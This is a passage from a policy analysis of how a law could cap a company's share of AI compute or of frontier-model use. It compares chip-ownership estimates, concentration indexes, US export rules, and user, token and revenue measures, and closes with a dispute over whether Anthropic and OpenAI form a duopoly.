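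American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* also objects that a government with shares in the dominant firms would protect them from competition. The bill partly addresses this by giving the fund half of any newcomer whose receipts passed $200 million, so the fund would lose less from an older company's decline. The fund also couldn't use its money for bailouts. Companies or their shareholders may still challenge the transfer as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

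The bill also requires a structural separation, but it divides companies differently from Jayapal's. The Federal Trade Commission would have to make each company separate its AI business, including data centres, chips and models, from its other businesses within 90 days. Amazon would have to separate its AI business from its online shop but could keep its AI data centres and its Nova models together, whereas Jayapal's bill would split the data centres from Nova. Sanders's separation mainly defines the business that the public would half own. Amazon would still have the same reasons to disadvantage Anthropic.

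### The case for structural separation

AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* suggests several forms of separation. Lawmakers could keep cloud companies out of the market for AI models, make the largest technology companies sell their cloud businesses, or stop chip designers from investing in AI developers. These would have quite different effects. If Google sold its cloud business, developers who rented from that business would have a neutral supplier if Google kept its models, but not if the models were sold too.

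Narechania and Sitaraman argue that companies with power over chips and cloud computing can use it to favour their own models and applications, or to tie one product to another. Fewer independent model and application developers then survive, and customers have less choice. Separating these businesses would remove the incentive, so a regulator would not have to detect and prove each act of favouritism.

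They answer three common objections to regulating the structure of the industry. One is that AI changes too quickly. They reply that the basic organisation of the supply chain is stable, and that waiting gives the largest companies time to entrench themselves. This is only partly convincing. The stages are the same as when they wrote in 2024, but the suppliers have changed. They described ChatGPT's model as running on Microsoft's cloud, but OpenAI's main suppliers now also include Oracle and CoreWeave, so OpenAI depends less on any one of them.

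Another objection is that regulation slows innovation. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that integrated companies already slow it by leaving less room for independent ones. Their example of a rule that helps innovation is an interoperability requirement, which makes different companies' products work together. Separation is much more drastic, and the example is weak evidence that it would also help innovation.

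They argue more convincingly against the claim that freely downloadable models make intervention unnecessary. Such models help a business that cannot get access to a proprietary one, but the business still needs its own or someone else's chips to run them.

Economists have a more specific objection to splitting up successive stages of production, which is that customers can end up paying two monopoly markups instead of one. They call this double marginalisation. Suppose that at a price of P customers buy 100 − P units of AI service, and that the computing for each unit costs 20. A monopolist that owns both the data centres and the model makes the most profit by charging 60 and selling 40 units. If lawmakers split it into a cloud company and a model developer, each still a monopolist, each adds its own markup. The cloud company charges the developer 60 per unit, and the developer charges customers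 80 and sells 20 units. Customers pay a third more per unit, and the two companies' combined profit falls from 1,600 to 1,200.

The problem goes away if competition among cloud companies brings the price of computing down to 20, because the developer will then charge 60 again. Akimitsu's HHI of about 1,410 for cloud platforms suggests that the real increase would be smaller than in this example. Still, separation is safer when several cloud companies compete, and a cap on shares of rentable capacity could help preserve that competition.

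### Proposals that name a number

A search in early December 2026 found no proposal to limit one company to a percentage of AI compute or model use. The closest proposals would set absolute limits. Connor Leahy, the head of the start-up Conjecture, recommended a cap on how much computing power AI companies use, according to Semafor's *White House Could Force Cloud Companies to Disclose AI Customers*. A Sanders bill to pause AI development would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, as Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*.

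The Biden administration planned to cap how much compute US companies could export to particular countries, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. *Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, objected that a seller could hardly know whether its next sale would put a country over the cap unless the government added up every company's sales, including foreign companies' sales. A share cap would have the same problem, because a company can't calculate its share without knowing how much everyone else owns.

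No single quantity covers every harm, so a legislature worried about several of them would need several rules.

| Harm | Quantity to limit | Design that fits | Limit that would miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High prices for compute | Share of the capacity offered for rent | Cap on rentable capacity | Share of all chips owned |
| High prices for models | Share of paid model use | Cap on paid use, though it may itself raise prices | Share of chips owned |
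| Refusal to supply rivals | Share of compute held by companies that also sell models | Structural separation with a ban on cross-equity stakes | Share of model use |
| Influence over what people read and believe | Share of people's use of AI for information, counted by underlying model | Audience-share test like Germany's | Share of compute or revenue |
| Means to overpower others | Share of compute a company can direct, owned or rented | Cap that counts rented chips and internal use | Share of public model use |

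## Measuring a company's share of AI compute

To apply a cap on AI compute, a regulator has to know how much compute each company has and how much exists in total. Companies rarely disclose their numbers, so nobody can add them up to get the total. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks who owns AI chips and, separately, who uses them.

### Who owns the chips

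Epoch AI combines the reported revenue of Nvidia and other chip designers with estimates of prices to work out how many chips of each model they have sold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the organisation then divides the chips among owners. Epoch AI assigns Google's custom chips, called TPUs, to Google, and Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because Nvidia has many customers and doesn't publish a breakdown of sales by customer.

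Nvidia tells investors what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its four or five largest customers as a group, usually about half. Epoch AI divides that share among the customers using analysts' figures, such as Bloomberg's estimate that Microsoft accounts for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue. It then checks the results against each company's capital spending. If Meta had kept its estimated 11% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in 2025, the share of its capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen even though it was investing heavily in AI. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%. It also adds 3–6% to the hyperscalers' chip counts, because they pay 5–10% less than smaller buyers and so get more chips per dollar.

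Some companies disclose more than others. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, told US securities regulators that it had 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024. For xAI, now part of SpaceX, Epoch AI relies on its own capacity estimates for the company's two large data centres in the Memphis area.

Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure (8-bit numbers are a low-precision format common in AI). A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The conversion method can change a company's measured share, just as the UHF discount changed a broadcaster's measured reach. Epoch AI considers its method most accurate for training, which usually depends on calculation speed.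 Running a model can depend more on how fast a chip moves data in and out of memory.

By this measure, companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Google owned about 5 million of them, or 25%. An article reposted on longform.social gives Epoch AI's figures for the other hyperscalers: just under 3.5 million for Microsoft, 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over 1 million for Oracle. Epoch AI calculates that the five companies together owned 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024.

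The figure of 5 million for Google is a central estimate. Epoch AI is 90% confident that the true number is between 4.25 million and 5.85 million, which would be 21% to 29% of 20 million. A regulator relying only on this estimate could not tell whether Google had exceeded a 25% cap.

Corrections to these estimates can also change a company's share by several points. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in March the organisation cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, after Amazon disclosed some volumes. Each of these chips has about two thirds of the computing power of an H100, so the old estimate would have put Amazon's share at about 15.5% instead of 12.5%. In April, Epoch AI found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, which added about 5% to the world total. That error would have lowered Google's share from 25% to 24%.

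Smuggling affects who owns the chips more than how many there are, because Nvidia's sales already include chips that smugglers later take to China. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China this way by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about 3% of the world total.

### Who uses the chips

OpenAI owns very little hardware, so Epoch AI estimates its compute use from electricity. OpenAI has disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes OpenAI's rented chips are the same mix Nvidia was selling when OpenAI added them (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). Suppose OpenAI added 100 megawatts in a year when 60% of Nvidia's sales, weighted by power use, were H100s and 40% were older A100s. Epoch AI would count 60 megawatts of H100s and 40 of A100s, then convert both to H100-equivalents.

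This method gives OpenAI 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch AI also divided OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion by typical rental prices, after adjusting for growth during the year, and got 1.64 million. The two methods use different data, so their agreement is good evidence that the estimate is about right.

The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.19 million depends mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. That is roughly three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have cheaper chips, or it may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or OpenAI may have misjudged Anthropic's capacity.

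The share held by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is harder still to measure, because Google doesn't say how much of its compute the laboratory gets. Epoch AI estimates that about 69% of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were installed and running at the end of 2025, and that 46% of the running chips served DeepMind's research and models, which gives DeepMind about 1.58 million. The 46% is partly guesswork, and Epoch AI thinks the true figure could be from 32% to 67%. A similar calculation gives about 1 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs, after excluding the chips used to choose posts and advertisements for Meta's social networks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) concludes that OpenAI may have had a narrow lead over DeepMind, but that the ranges overlap too much to be sure.

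A company's share of AI compute depends on which total is used. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents were about 9% of all those sold by the end of 2025, but many of the chips sold were still on their way to data centres. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running and OpenAI used 11% of them. If it takes six months, only 12 million were running and OpenAI's share was 14.5%. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) puts OpenAI's share at 10–15% at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If both kept that pace in 2026, an 11% share would become about 14.5% by the end of the year.

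The table compares shares of AI compute owned and used at the end of 2025. Ownership shares are out of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold, and use shares are out of the 16 million running.

| Company | Share of compute owned | Share used for its own frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 17% | No estimate |
| Amazon | 12.5% | No estimate |
| Meta | 11.5% | 6% |
| Oracle | 5% | No estimate |
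| SpaceX (xAI) | 3% | 4% |
| OpenAI | Very little | 11% |
| Anthropic | Very little | 7% |

### How the measure changes the share

A 10% cap on ownership would apply to Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Among the five frontier developers with estimates, a 10% cap on use would clearly affect only OpenAI, with DeepMind on the borderline. A single rental contract can change shares of use without changing who owns the chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent SpaceX's whole Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Based on each company's compute at the end of 2025, that contract would raise Anthropic's share of use from 7% to 9% and cut SpaceX's from 4% to 2%. Attribution rules would determine which company the chips count towards.

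Use is also harder to define. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on their own clouds for their own customers. Epoch AI includes that computing in Anthropic's total, because Anthropic pays for it, and leaves it out of OpenAI's, because Microsoft paid for it in 2025. Whether it is counted changes each developer's total by roughly 10–25%, so OpenAI's share could be nearly 14% instead of 11%.

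#### The world or one country

Enforcing a national cap would require knowing where the chips are. Epoch AI's ownership data doesn't cover location, so the organisation uses customs records and data on domestic chip production for that. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If all of Google's chips were in the United States, its 25% of world compute would be 35% of American compute. If half of them were abroad, its share would be 17%. Google could therefore be well above or somewhat below a 20% national cap, depending only on where its chips are. An American cap would give companies near the limit a reason to build their next data centre abroad.

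The figures for China also depend on what is counted. Chinese companies own just over 5% of world compute, excluding smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with confidence only to within a factor of ten. China's share is larger when measured in chips instead of computing power, because many of its chips are less powerful. Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter that summarises Epoch AI's data, gives China 18% of the AI chips supplied between 2022 and June 2026 but less than 10% of the computing power.

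#### Everything installed or this year's purchases

Google had about 1.36 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and nearly 5 million a year later, so it added 3.6 million in 2025. The world total roughly tripled that year to 20 million, an increase of about 13 million. Google had about 20% of the world's stock at the beginning of the year, 27% of the year's additions and 25% of the stock at the end. A regulator would see that a company's share was growing earlier with a cap on purchases than with a cap on stock.

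But purchases can vary widely from quarter to quarter. Broadcom, which makes TPUs for Google, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. Under a quarterly cap, a supplier's delivery schedule might put a company over the limit in September and well under it by December. A limit on purchases averaged over a year would avoid some of this. Broadcom's shipments are also no longer an exact measure of Google's purchases, because Broadcom planned to sell TPUs directly to other customers, including Anthropic.

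With a cap on the stock, the problem is whether to count old chips. The stock is growing so fast that chips from 2022 and 2023 are a small part of it, so in most years counting them would make little difference. If growth slowed, old chips would make up more of the total, and a company could lower its measured share by persuading the regulator to keep counting its rivals' obsolete chips.

#### All chips or the newest

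In November 2026 Epoch AI published the Inference Performance Index, a new unit for comparing how well chips run AI agents (programs that carry out long, multi-step tasks). The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can handle at once when each request includes a long history of earlier text. It accounts for memory and the connections between chips as well as calculation speed. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that by this measure Nvidia's GB300, one of its newest Blackwell chips, has eight times the capacity of the older H200. The GB300's advantage in peak calculation speed is much smaller.

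Blackwell chips made up about 50% of the world's peak computing power in mid-2026 but 73% of its capacity to run agents. A company that owned 20% of peak computing power, all in an average mix of Blackwells, would have about 29% of the capacity to run agents and 40% of all Blackwell compute. A company with the same 20% in older or rival chips would have about 11% of agent capacity and no Blackwells. Both companies would be under a 25% cap on peak computing power, but the first would exceed a 25% cap on agent capacity or Blackwell compute.

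The new index isn't clearly a better basis for a law than peak operations, a cruder measure that anyone can look up on a specification sheet. The index calculates what the hardware could do, and when Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput. The index also assumes a particular kind of workload, which may not be typical in three years.

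#### Training or all uses

A legislature worried about who builds the most powerful models might want to count only the compute that companies use for research and training. OpenAI used roughly half of its compute for this in 2025 and the rest to serve its products, so its total would fall to about 900,000 H100-equivalents. Most of its rivals' totals would also fall, and Meta could leave out the half or so of its chips that run its recommendation systems.

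The same chips can serve customers or train frontier models, so a developer could serve customers during the regulator's measuring period and start a large training run the day after. Epoch AI has no fixed definition of frontier work, and its researchers are unsure how much of DeepMind's computing supports Google's ordinary products. A cap that counted all uses would include many chips that have nothing to do with frontier models, but a company could not get under it by relabelling its work.

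#### Chips or electricity

Power is easier to measure than compute because data centres have electricity meters. But measuring by power favours companies with efficient chips, because it understates their compute. More than half of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, measured by power, was probably Trainium2. These chips provide about 750 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of about 980 for a mix of Nvidia chips and TPUs. As a result, Anthropic had about 74% as much power as OpenAI but only 68% as much compute. Power is also a poor guide to changes in compute over time, because chips improve. OpenAI's power tripled in 2025, while its compute more than quadrupled.

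A law based on power would also need to define whether it covers the power used by the chips or by the whole site. The chips in a data centre draw only about half of its electricity, and the rest goes to other server parts, networking and cooling. If two companies had identical data centres, but one reported the power of its chips and the other the power of its whole site, the second would appear to have about twice as much compute.

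Ranking companies by customers' cloud spending gives yet another order. Amazon is first by this measure, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*, but third in AI chips. Most of the cloud market is ordinary business computing, so cloud revenue would be a poor substitute for a count of AI chips.

For most purposes, H100-equivalents that are installed and running are the best available measure of a company's share. This measure excludes chips in warehouses, and a regulator can calculate it from an inventory and public specifications. The regulator would need to set the conversion factors before each measuring period so that companies could plan. It could also publish shares by agent capacity, to see whether the two measures were diverging.

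### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for AI compute

If Google has 25% of world compute and the other four hyperscalers split their 46% equally, each of the four has 11.5%. The five then contribute 25² + 4 × 11.5² = 625 + 529 = 1,154 points to the HHI, well below the 1,800 threshold in the US merger guidelines.

The shares in the table are less equal, so they give a higher number. The sum of the squares of 25, 17, 12.5, 11.5 and 5 is about 1,230. CoreWeave, probably the sixth-largest owner with about 4%, adds only 18 points, and xAI adds 8. Even if companies as large as CoreWeave owned all the remaining compute, the total would be only about 1,350.

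Five companies own 71% of the compute, but the index is only 1,230, about what eight equal companies would produce, which would suggest a fairly competitive market. The index squares each company's share, which gives most of the weight to the largest company. It therefore stays low as long as no company is far ahead, even if a small group owns nearly all the compute.

Under the merger guidelines, neither condition for presuming harm would apply to a merger of Microsoft and Amazon, the world's second- and third-largest owners of AI chips. On these figures, the merger would raise the index by 2 × 17 × 12.5 = 425 points, to at most about 1,775, and the new company would have 29.5%, just under the 30% in the guidelines. In practice the agencies would probably look at a narrower market, such as the rental of AI chips in the United States, and might well object. A 25% cap on ownership would forbid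 the merger, and regulators would not have to define a market.

Where the market's boundary is drawn can affect measured concentration more than the choice of formula. If the five hyperscalers owned 86% of the compute in the United States, split among them in the same proportions as their world compute, their shares alone would bring the Herfindahl-Hirschman index there to 1,800. Akimitsu's review of the literature gives another example: between 1990 and 2014, concentration in American product markets rose when economists measured it nationally and fell when they measured it locally.

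The index also treats all the companies as independent rivals, although they depend on each other. Meta has agreed to rent chips from Google and CoreWeave, and Microsoft rents some capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it out to its own customers. The HHI would be the same if none of these contracts existed. It is useful as a summary of the shares, but a legislature that wanted to limit the largest owners would do better to look at the shares themselves.

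### Shares in US export rules

The United States has included limits based on shares of AI compute in its export rules, though for a different purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last week of the Biden administration. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes the rule's main tools as relative shares and absolute caps on the chips that companies could deploy in each country.

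The rule exempted eighteen close allies, capped chip sales to about 120 other countries and continued to block sales to China and other countries of concern, according to MeriTalk. A company headquartered in the United States or an allied country could apply for a trusted status, called universal validated end user, if it met strict security standards. It could then place up to 7% of its global AI computing capacity in any one capped country and up to 25% outside the allied group in total. An American company also had to keep at least half of its capacity in the United States.

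The 7% limit applied to the share of a company's own worldwide capacity that it placed in one country. A cloud company with 1 million H100-equivalents could have put up to 70,000 in Brazil, or 140,000 if it doubled in size. The rule affected where a company could build, but a company with half of the world's compute could have complied as easily as one with 1%.

The caps on countries were absolute numbers of GPUs. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explained that a government could double its country's cap from 50,000 to 100,000 advanced GPUs by signing an agreement to align its export controls and other policies with those of the United States. Orders of up to about 1,700 GPUs didn't count towards the cap, so thirty buyers with one such order each could have brought in 51,000 GPUs, more than the ordinary national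 cap, without using up any of it. Companies could evade a cap in the same way if it exempted small purchases and didn't add up those of related firms.

The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, just before most companies had to comply with it, so there is no record of how companies would have calculated their percentages or how officials would have checked them. The AGORA database of AI laws and policies lists the rule as defunct in its entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*.

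The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) uses a different kind of share. It limits the amount of a product that goes to China to 50% of the amount that goes to customers in the United States. The rule lets officials consider applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips to China case by case, whereas they previously presumed they would refuse. The exporter must also certify that there is enough supply of the chip in the United States and that making chips for China won't take factory capacity away from American customers.

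The percentage here is sales to China divided by sales to Americans, not by total sales. If Nvidia sold 1 million H200s in the United States, it could sell up to 500,000 to China, or a third of the H200s sold in the two countries. Because the limit depends on American purchases, it stops growing once Americans switch from the H200 to newer chips, even if Chinese buyers want more.

The exporter can calculate its percentage from its own sales records, and the government relies largely on the exporter's certification for the volumes. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export. The laboratory can confirm only how powerful a chip is, not how many the exporter sold in the United States or whether the American buyers kept them.

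The 2026 rule also uses a unit that regulators could adopt for a cap, "total processing performance." The rule applies to chips that score below 21,000, JD Supra reports. Under export law, the score is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. Dividing another chip's score by 15,800 gives nearly the same result as Epoch AI's conversion to H100-equivalents. Chip exporters already have to know these scores, so a regulator wouldn't have to invent a new unit, though this one also leaves out memory.

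Neither rule limits how much of a country's compute one company may have. A single firm could have bought every chip allowed under a country's 50,000-chip cap, and one Chinese company could receive every H200 that Nvidia may sell to China. A limit on a country can increase concentration inside it, because the largest firms are likely to outbid the others for a fixed supply.

A cap on companies would also be harder to certify. A company can check its compliance with the 7% and 50% limits from its own records, but to check a share cap it would also need its rivals' figures. The practical solution is for each company to report its chips to the regulator in confidence, and for the regulator to publish only the total. A company could then divide its holdings by the latest official total. Since the stock of compute roughly tripled in 2025, the regulator would need to publish that total at least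 every quarter. If the stock tripled every year, a company that kept exactly 20% of it would appear to have about 26% when using a total three months old.

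## Measuring a company's share of access to frontier models

A regulator can't tell from a company's chip count how many people depend on its models. No public record covers all model use, and which company is largest depends on which partial measure is used.

### Users and sessions

OpenAI has the most users. The market-research firm Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT had 1.11 billion monthly users in May 2026, compared with 662 million for Google's Gemini and 245 million for Anthropic's Claude. According to Business Standard's *ChatGPT market share slips below 50% as Gemini, Claude gain ground*, this gave ChatGPT 46.4% of the market for AI assistants, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%. These percentages imply a total of about 2.4 billion users, which seems to count people once for each assistant they use. ChatGPT's share had been 52.8% in December. ChatGPT then gained about 60 million users,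 but its rivals gained more. Under a 50% cap, OpenAI would have been over the limit in December and below it by May, even though it had gained users.

User counts give someone who asks one question a month the same weight as someone who works with a model all day. Graphite, another research firm, counted sessions instead and estimated that ChatGPT had more than 81% of the web and app sessions on six chatbots in September, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). Gemini may have many occasional users because Google builds it into Android phones. Business Standard's *AI Assistant Market* reports that about 81% of Gemini's users are on Android, compared with 70% of ChatGPT's, although Gemini is also popular on iPhones.

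Neither measure covers businesses that use a model through an API, and both include many people who pay nothing. Asianet Newsable's *a16z report* says that only 4.5% of US consumers had a paid personal subscription to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in August, and that the top tenth of spenders accounted for about half of consumer spending. These figures come from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture-capital firm that has invested in OpenAI.

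### Tokens

Models process text in fragments called tokens, so token counts reflect how heavily people use each model. The best academic data come from *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026), which analyses 380 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 models. The data include what customers paid.

In April 2026, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) for model developers on OpenRouter was 1,117 by tokens and 3,436 by spending. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, explain much of the gap because they processed 48% of the tokens but received 15% of the spending. The square of the largest developer's percentage share can't exceed the index, so no developer had more than about 33% of tokens. The index can't exceed 100 times that share, so some developer had at least 34% of spending. A 34%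 cap would therefore have applied to at least one developer if shares were measured by spending, but to none if they were measured by tokens.

The trends also differ. Borri and colleagues found that the index fell 26% when measured by tokens but rose 72% when measured by dollars between January 2024 and April 2026.

Token counts give a token from a small, cheap model the same weight as one from a frontier model. *State of AI*, a study by OpenRouter and a16z, found that over half of open-model use was for role-play and storytelling. Repeated text also inflates the count. By April, between 40% and 50% of all tokens on OpenRouter were text that the provider had stored from an earlier request and did not have to process again.

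OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's tokens, and its customers are unusually likely to be developers who want to switch between models. Google reported processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in 2026. Borri and colleagues put the world total at 5 to 7 quadrillion, which would make Google's share 46–64%. But they extrapolated that total partly from Google's figure, and Google's count presumably includes text that its search engine and other products generate without anyone choosing to use Gemini.

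### Spending and revenue

Measuring share by spending gives more weight to the models that customers value most. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026), an industry paper, compares the main surveys of business customers. Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, found that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on language models in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. In January 2026 a16z, an OpenAI investor, surveyed 100 very large companies and found that 78% regularly used OpenAI's models and 44% regularly used Anthropic's. Each survey ranks the investor's own company first, which is a reason for caution, but both could be right because Menlo measured spending and a16z measured reach. An independent panel of about 1,000 companies had results similar to a16z's, with OpenAI near 85% and Anthropic near 55%.

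Developers' revenue includes sales to consumers as well as businesses. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion at the end of July and OpenAI's was over $40 billion. It cites estimates of $175–200 billion for the whole generative AI industry, which would give Anthropic a share of about 33–37% and OpenAI 20–23%. The Anthropic estimate is consistent with the company's later filing with US securities regulators, which reported third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

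These shares are not quite comparable because Anthropic and OpenAI record sales through cloud companies differently. If a customer pays Amazon $100 to use Claude, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and treats Amazon's cut as an expense. If a customer paid Microsoft $100 to use an OpenAI model in 2025, OpenAI recorded $20. OpenAI has received nothing from such sales since it and Microsoft renegotiated their contract in April 2026, Epoch AI reports. A regulator could avoid the problem by collecting data on what customers paid for each developer's models, whichever company billed them, though this would still leave out free use.

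The table shows the largest company by each measure. The dates and markets differ, so only the broad pattern is reliable.

| Measure | Largest company | Its share | Over a 50% cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of AI assistants | OpenAI | 46% | No |
| Sessions on six chatbots | OpenAI | 81% | Yes |
| Tokens processed worldwide | Google | 46–64% | Uncertain |
| Companies' spending on models, 2025 | Anthropic | 40% | No |
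| Generative AI revenue | Anthropic | 33–37% | No |

### When people use several models

Companies' reach, the measure the FCC used for television, can add up to far more than 100% because one person can use several models. Suppose that 100 people use AI models, of whom 80 use company A's, 50 use B's and 20 use C's. Reach then adds up to 150%, and the average person uses models from 1.5 companies. A's users mostly ask quick questions, while B's include programmers who run its models all day. Of every $100 the group spends, A gets $40, B $55 and C $5.

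| Company | Reach | Share of all users, counting each person once per model | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 53% | 40% |
| B | 50% | 33% | 55% |
| C | 20% | 13% | 5% |

Under a 50% cap, A is over the limit if the law measures reach or share of users, but only B is over it if the law measures spending. B's reach is exactly 50%, so if B gained one more user, both companies would be over the limit on reach.

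Competition also affects the measures differently. Suppose B attracts 30 more of the 100 people and A loses none. A's reach is still 80%, but its share of users falls to 80 out of 180, or 44%, so it no longer breaches that cap. This is roughly what happened to ChatGPT between December and May. A cap on reach would require A to turn people away even if all of them also used a rival. Such a cap makes sense only if the harm comes from the reach itself, for instance if one company could influence most voters.

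Using several models is common among businesses but less so among consumers. In the a16z survey that Costa cites, 81% of large companies used or were testing at least three families of models. About 20% of weekly ChatGPT web users also use Gemini, according to a16z figures in The Decoder's *New Top 100 AI list shows a maturing market where ChatGPT leads*.

A customer with several suppliers may still depend on one of them for a particular task. On OpenRouter, 70% of accounts have used at least two providers, but only 36% of applications used two or more models in the latest month of data. The typical application sent all its tokens to one model. A company's customers may therefore have other suppliers while the software they have built works with only one model. To find out how many customers could leave, a regulator would have to ask about individual applications.

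### Counting models

Akimitsu counted the frontier models each developer released and got a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of about 490 for 2025, equivalent to twenty equal-sized developers. When Akimitsu measured use instead, the index was equivalent to nearly nine. OpenRouter's April index, measured in dollars, was equivalent to about three.

The count is so much lower because it gives the same weight to a model with a billion users and one with none. *The ATOM Report*, a study of open models, found that by spring 2026 a handful of OpenAI's open models had more monthly downloads than all the models the French developer Mistral had ever released. Past downloads are also an unreliable guide to use. Meta's models have the second-highest download total, 476 million, but their share of the tokens on platforms that run open models fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero by August.

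Counts by country are also a poor guide to revenue. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in Akimitsu's data for 2025, and Chinese models had about 66% of use on OpenRouter in July 2026. Yet the six leading Chinese AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

A cap on a company's share of released models would also be easy to manipulate. A developer that released one model in three sizes could triple its count without gaining any users, and its rivals could lower its share by publishing minor variants of their own models.

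A more useful measure would count only models that score near the top of capability tests. OpenRouter keeps its capability rankings separate from its usage charts and takes many of the scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The result depends on the cut-off. If four developers' best models score 90, 88, 84 and 81, a cut-off three points below the top score includes two developers, and one ten points below includes all four.

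The result also depends on the task. The legal AI company Harvey, which had used only OpenAI's models, tested others in 2025. Costa reports that seven models, including three from other developers, beat Harvey's original system. Gemini was best at drafting, and an OpenAI model was best at pre-trial analysis.

A count of leading models shows how many alternatives a customer has, but it doesn't give any company a percentage that a law could cap. A regulator could instead use the tests to decide which models count as frontier models and measure each developer's share of spending on those. This would keep cheap models for role-play out of the total. It would also make the test makers' choices legally important, because moving the cut-off could put a company over the limit.

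### The dispute over a frontier duopoly

On 13 September 2026 David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI have a "duopoly on frontier intelligence", citing market share, revenue growth and model capability (text of post in Townhall, 2026). A month earlier Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, had called competition among developers of language models "pretty ferocious", citing the release of models almost every week by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others (Broadband Breakfast, *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*, 2026).

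Sacks was describing who is ahead, and Ferguson was describing how hard companies are trying to catch up or stay there. Both can be right, because a market can have two leaders that compete fiercely with each other. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to about $65 billion in the first seven months of 2026, overtaking OpenAI's.

Revenue figures support Sacks's claim best. Anthropic and OpenAI together have 53–60% of generative AI revenue on the figures above, and The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits 80 billion* reports that they take almost all of the revenue of AI start-ups. But the start-up figure leaves out Google, which is among the leaders on other measures. Gemini has well over twice as many users as Claude, and Google may process about half of the world's tokens. Revenue growth doesn't measure concentration, since a small company can grow faster than a dominant one.

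In August 2025, David Sacks counted five major American companies "vigorously competing" on frontier models, according to *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (Axios, 2025). By September 2026, he was arguing that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow AI development without waiting for the government's permission. That argument depends more on a lead in capability than on a share of sales. Sacks gave no test scores and acknowledged that he couldn't see what the companies had in their laboratories.

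Ferguson's measure has a different weakness. A new model counts as a release even if nobody uses it, and frequent releases from four companies don't show that a fifth could enter the market. He did say that the cost of building a competitive model seems to be falling, which would be better evidence. When the interviewer asked whether four or five large developers were enough, he declined to give a number.

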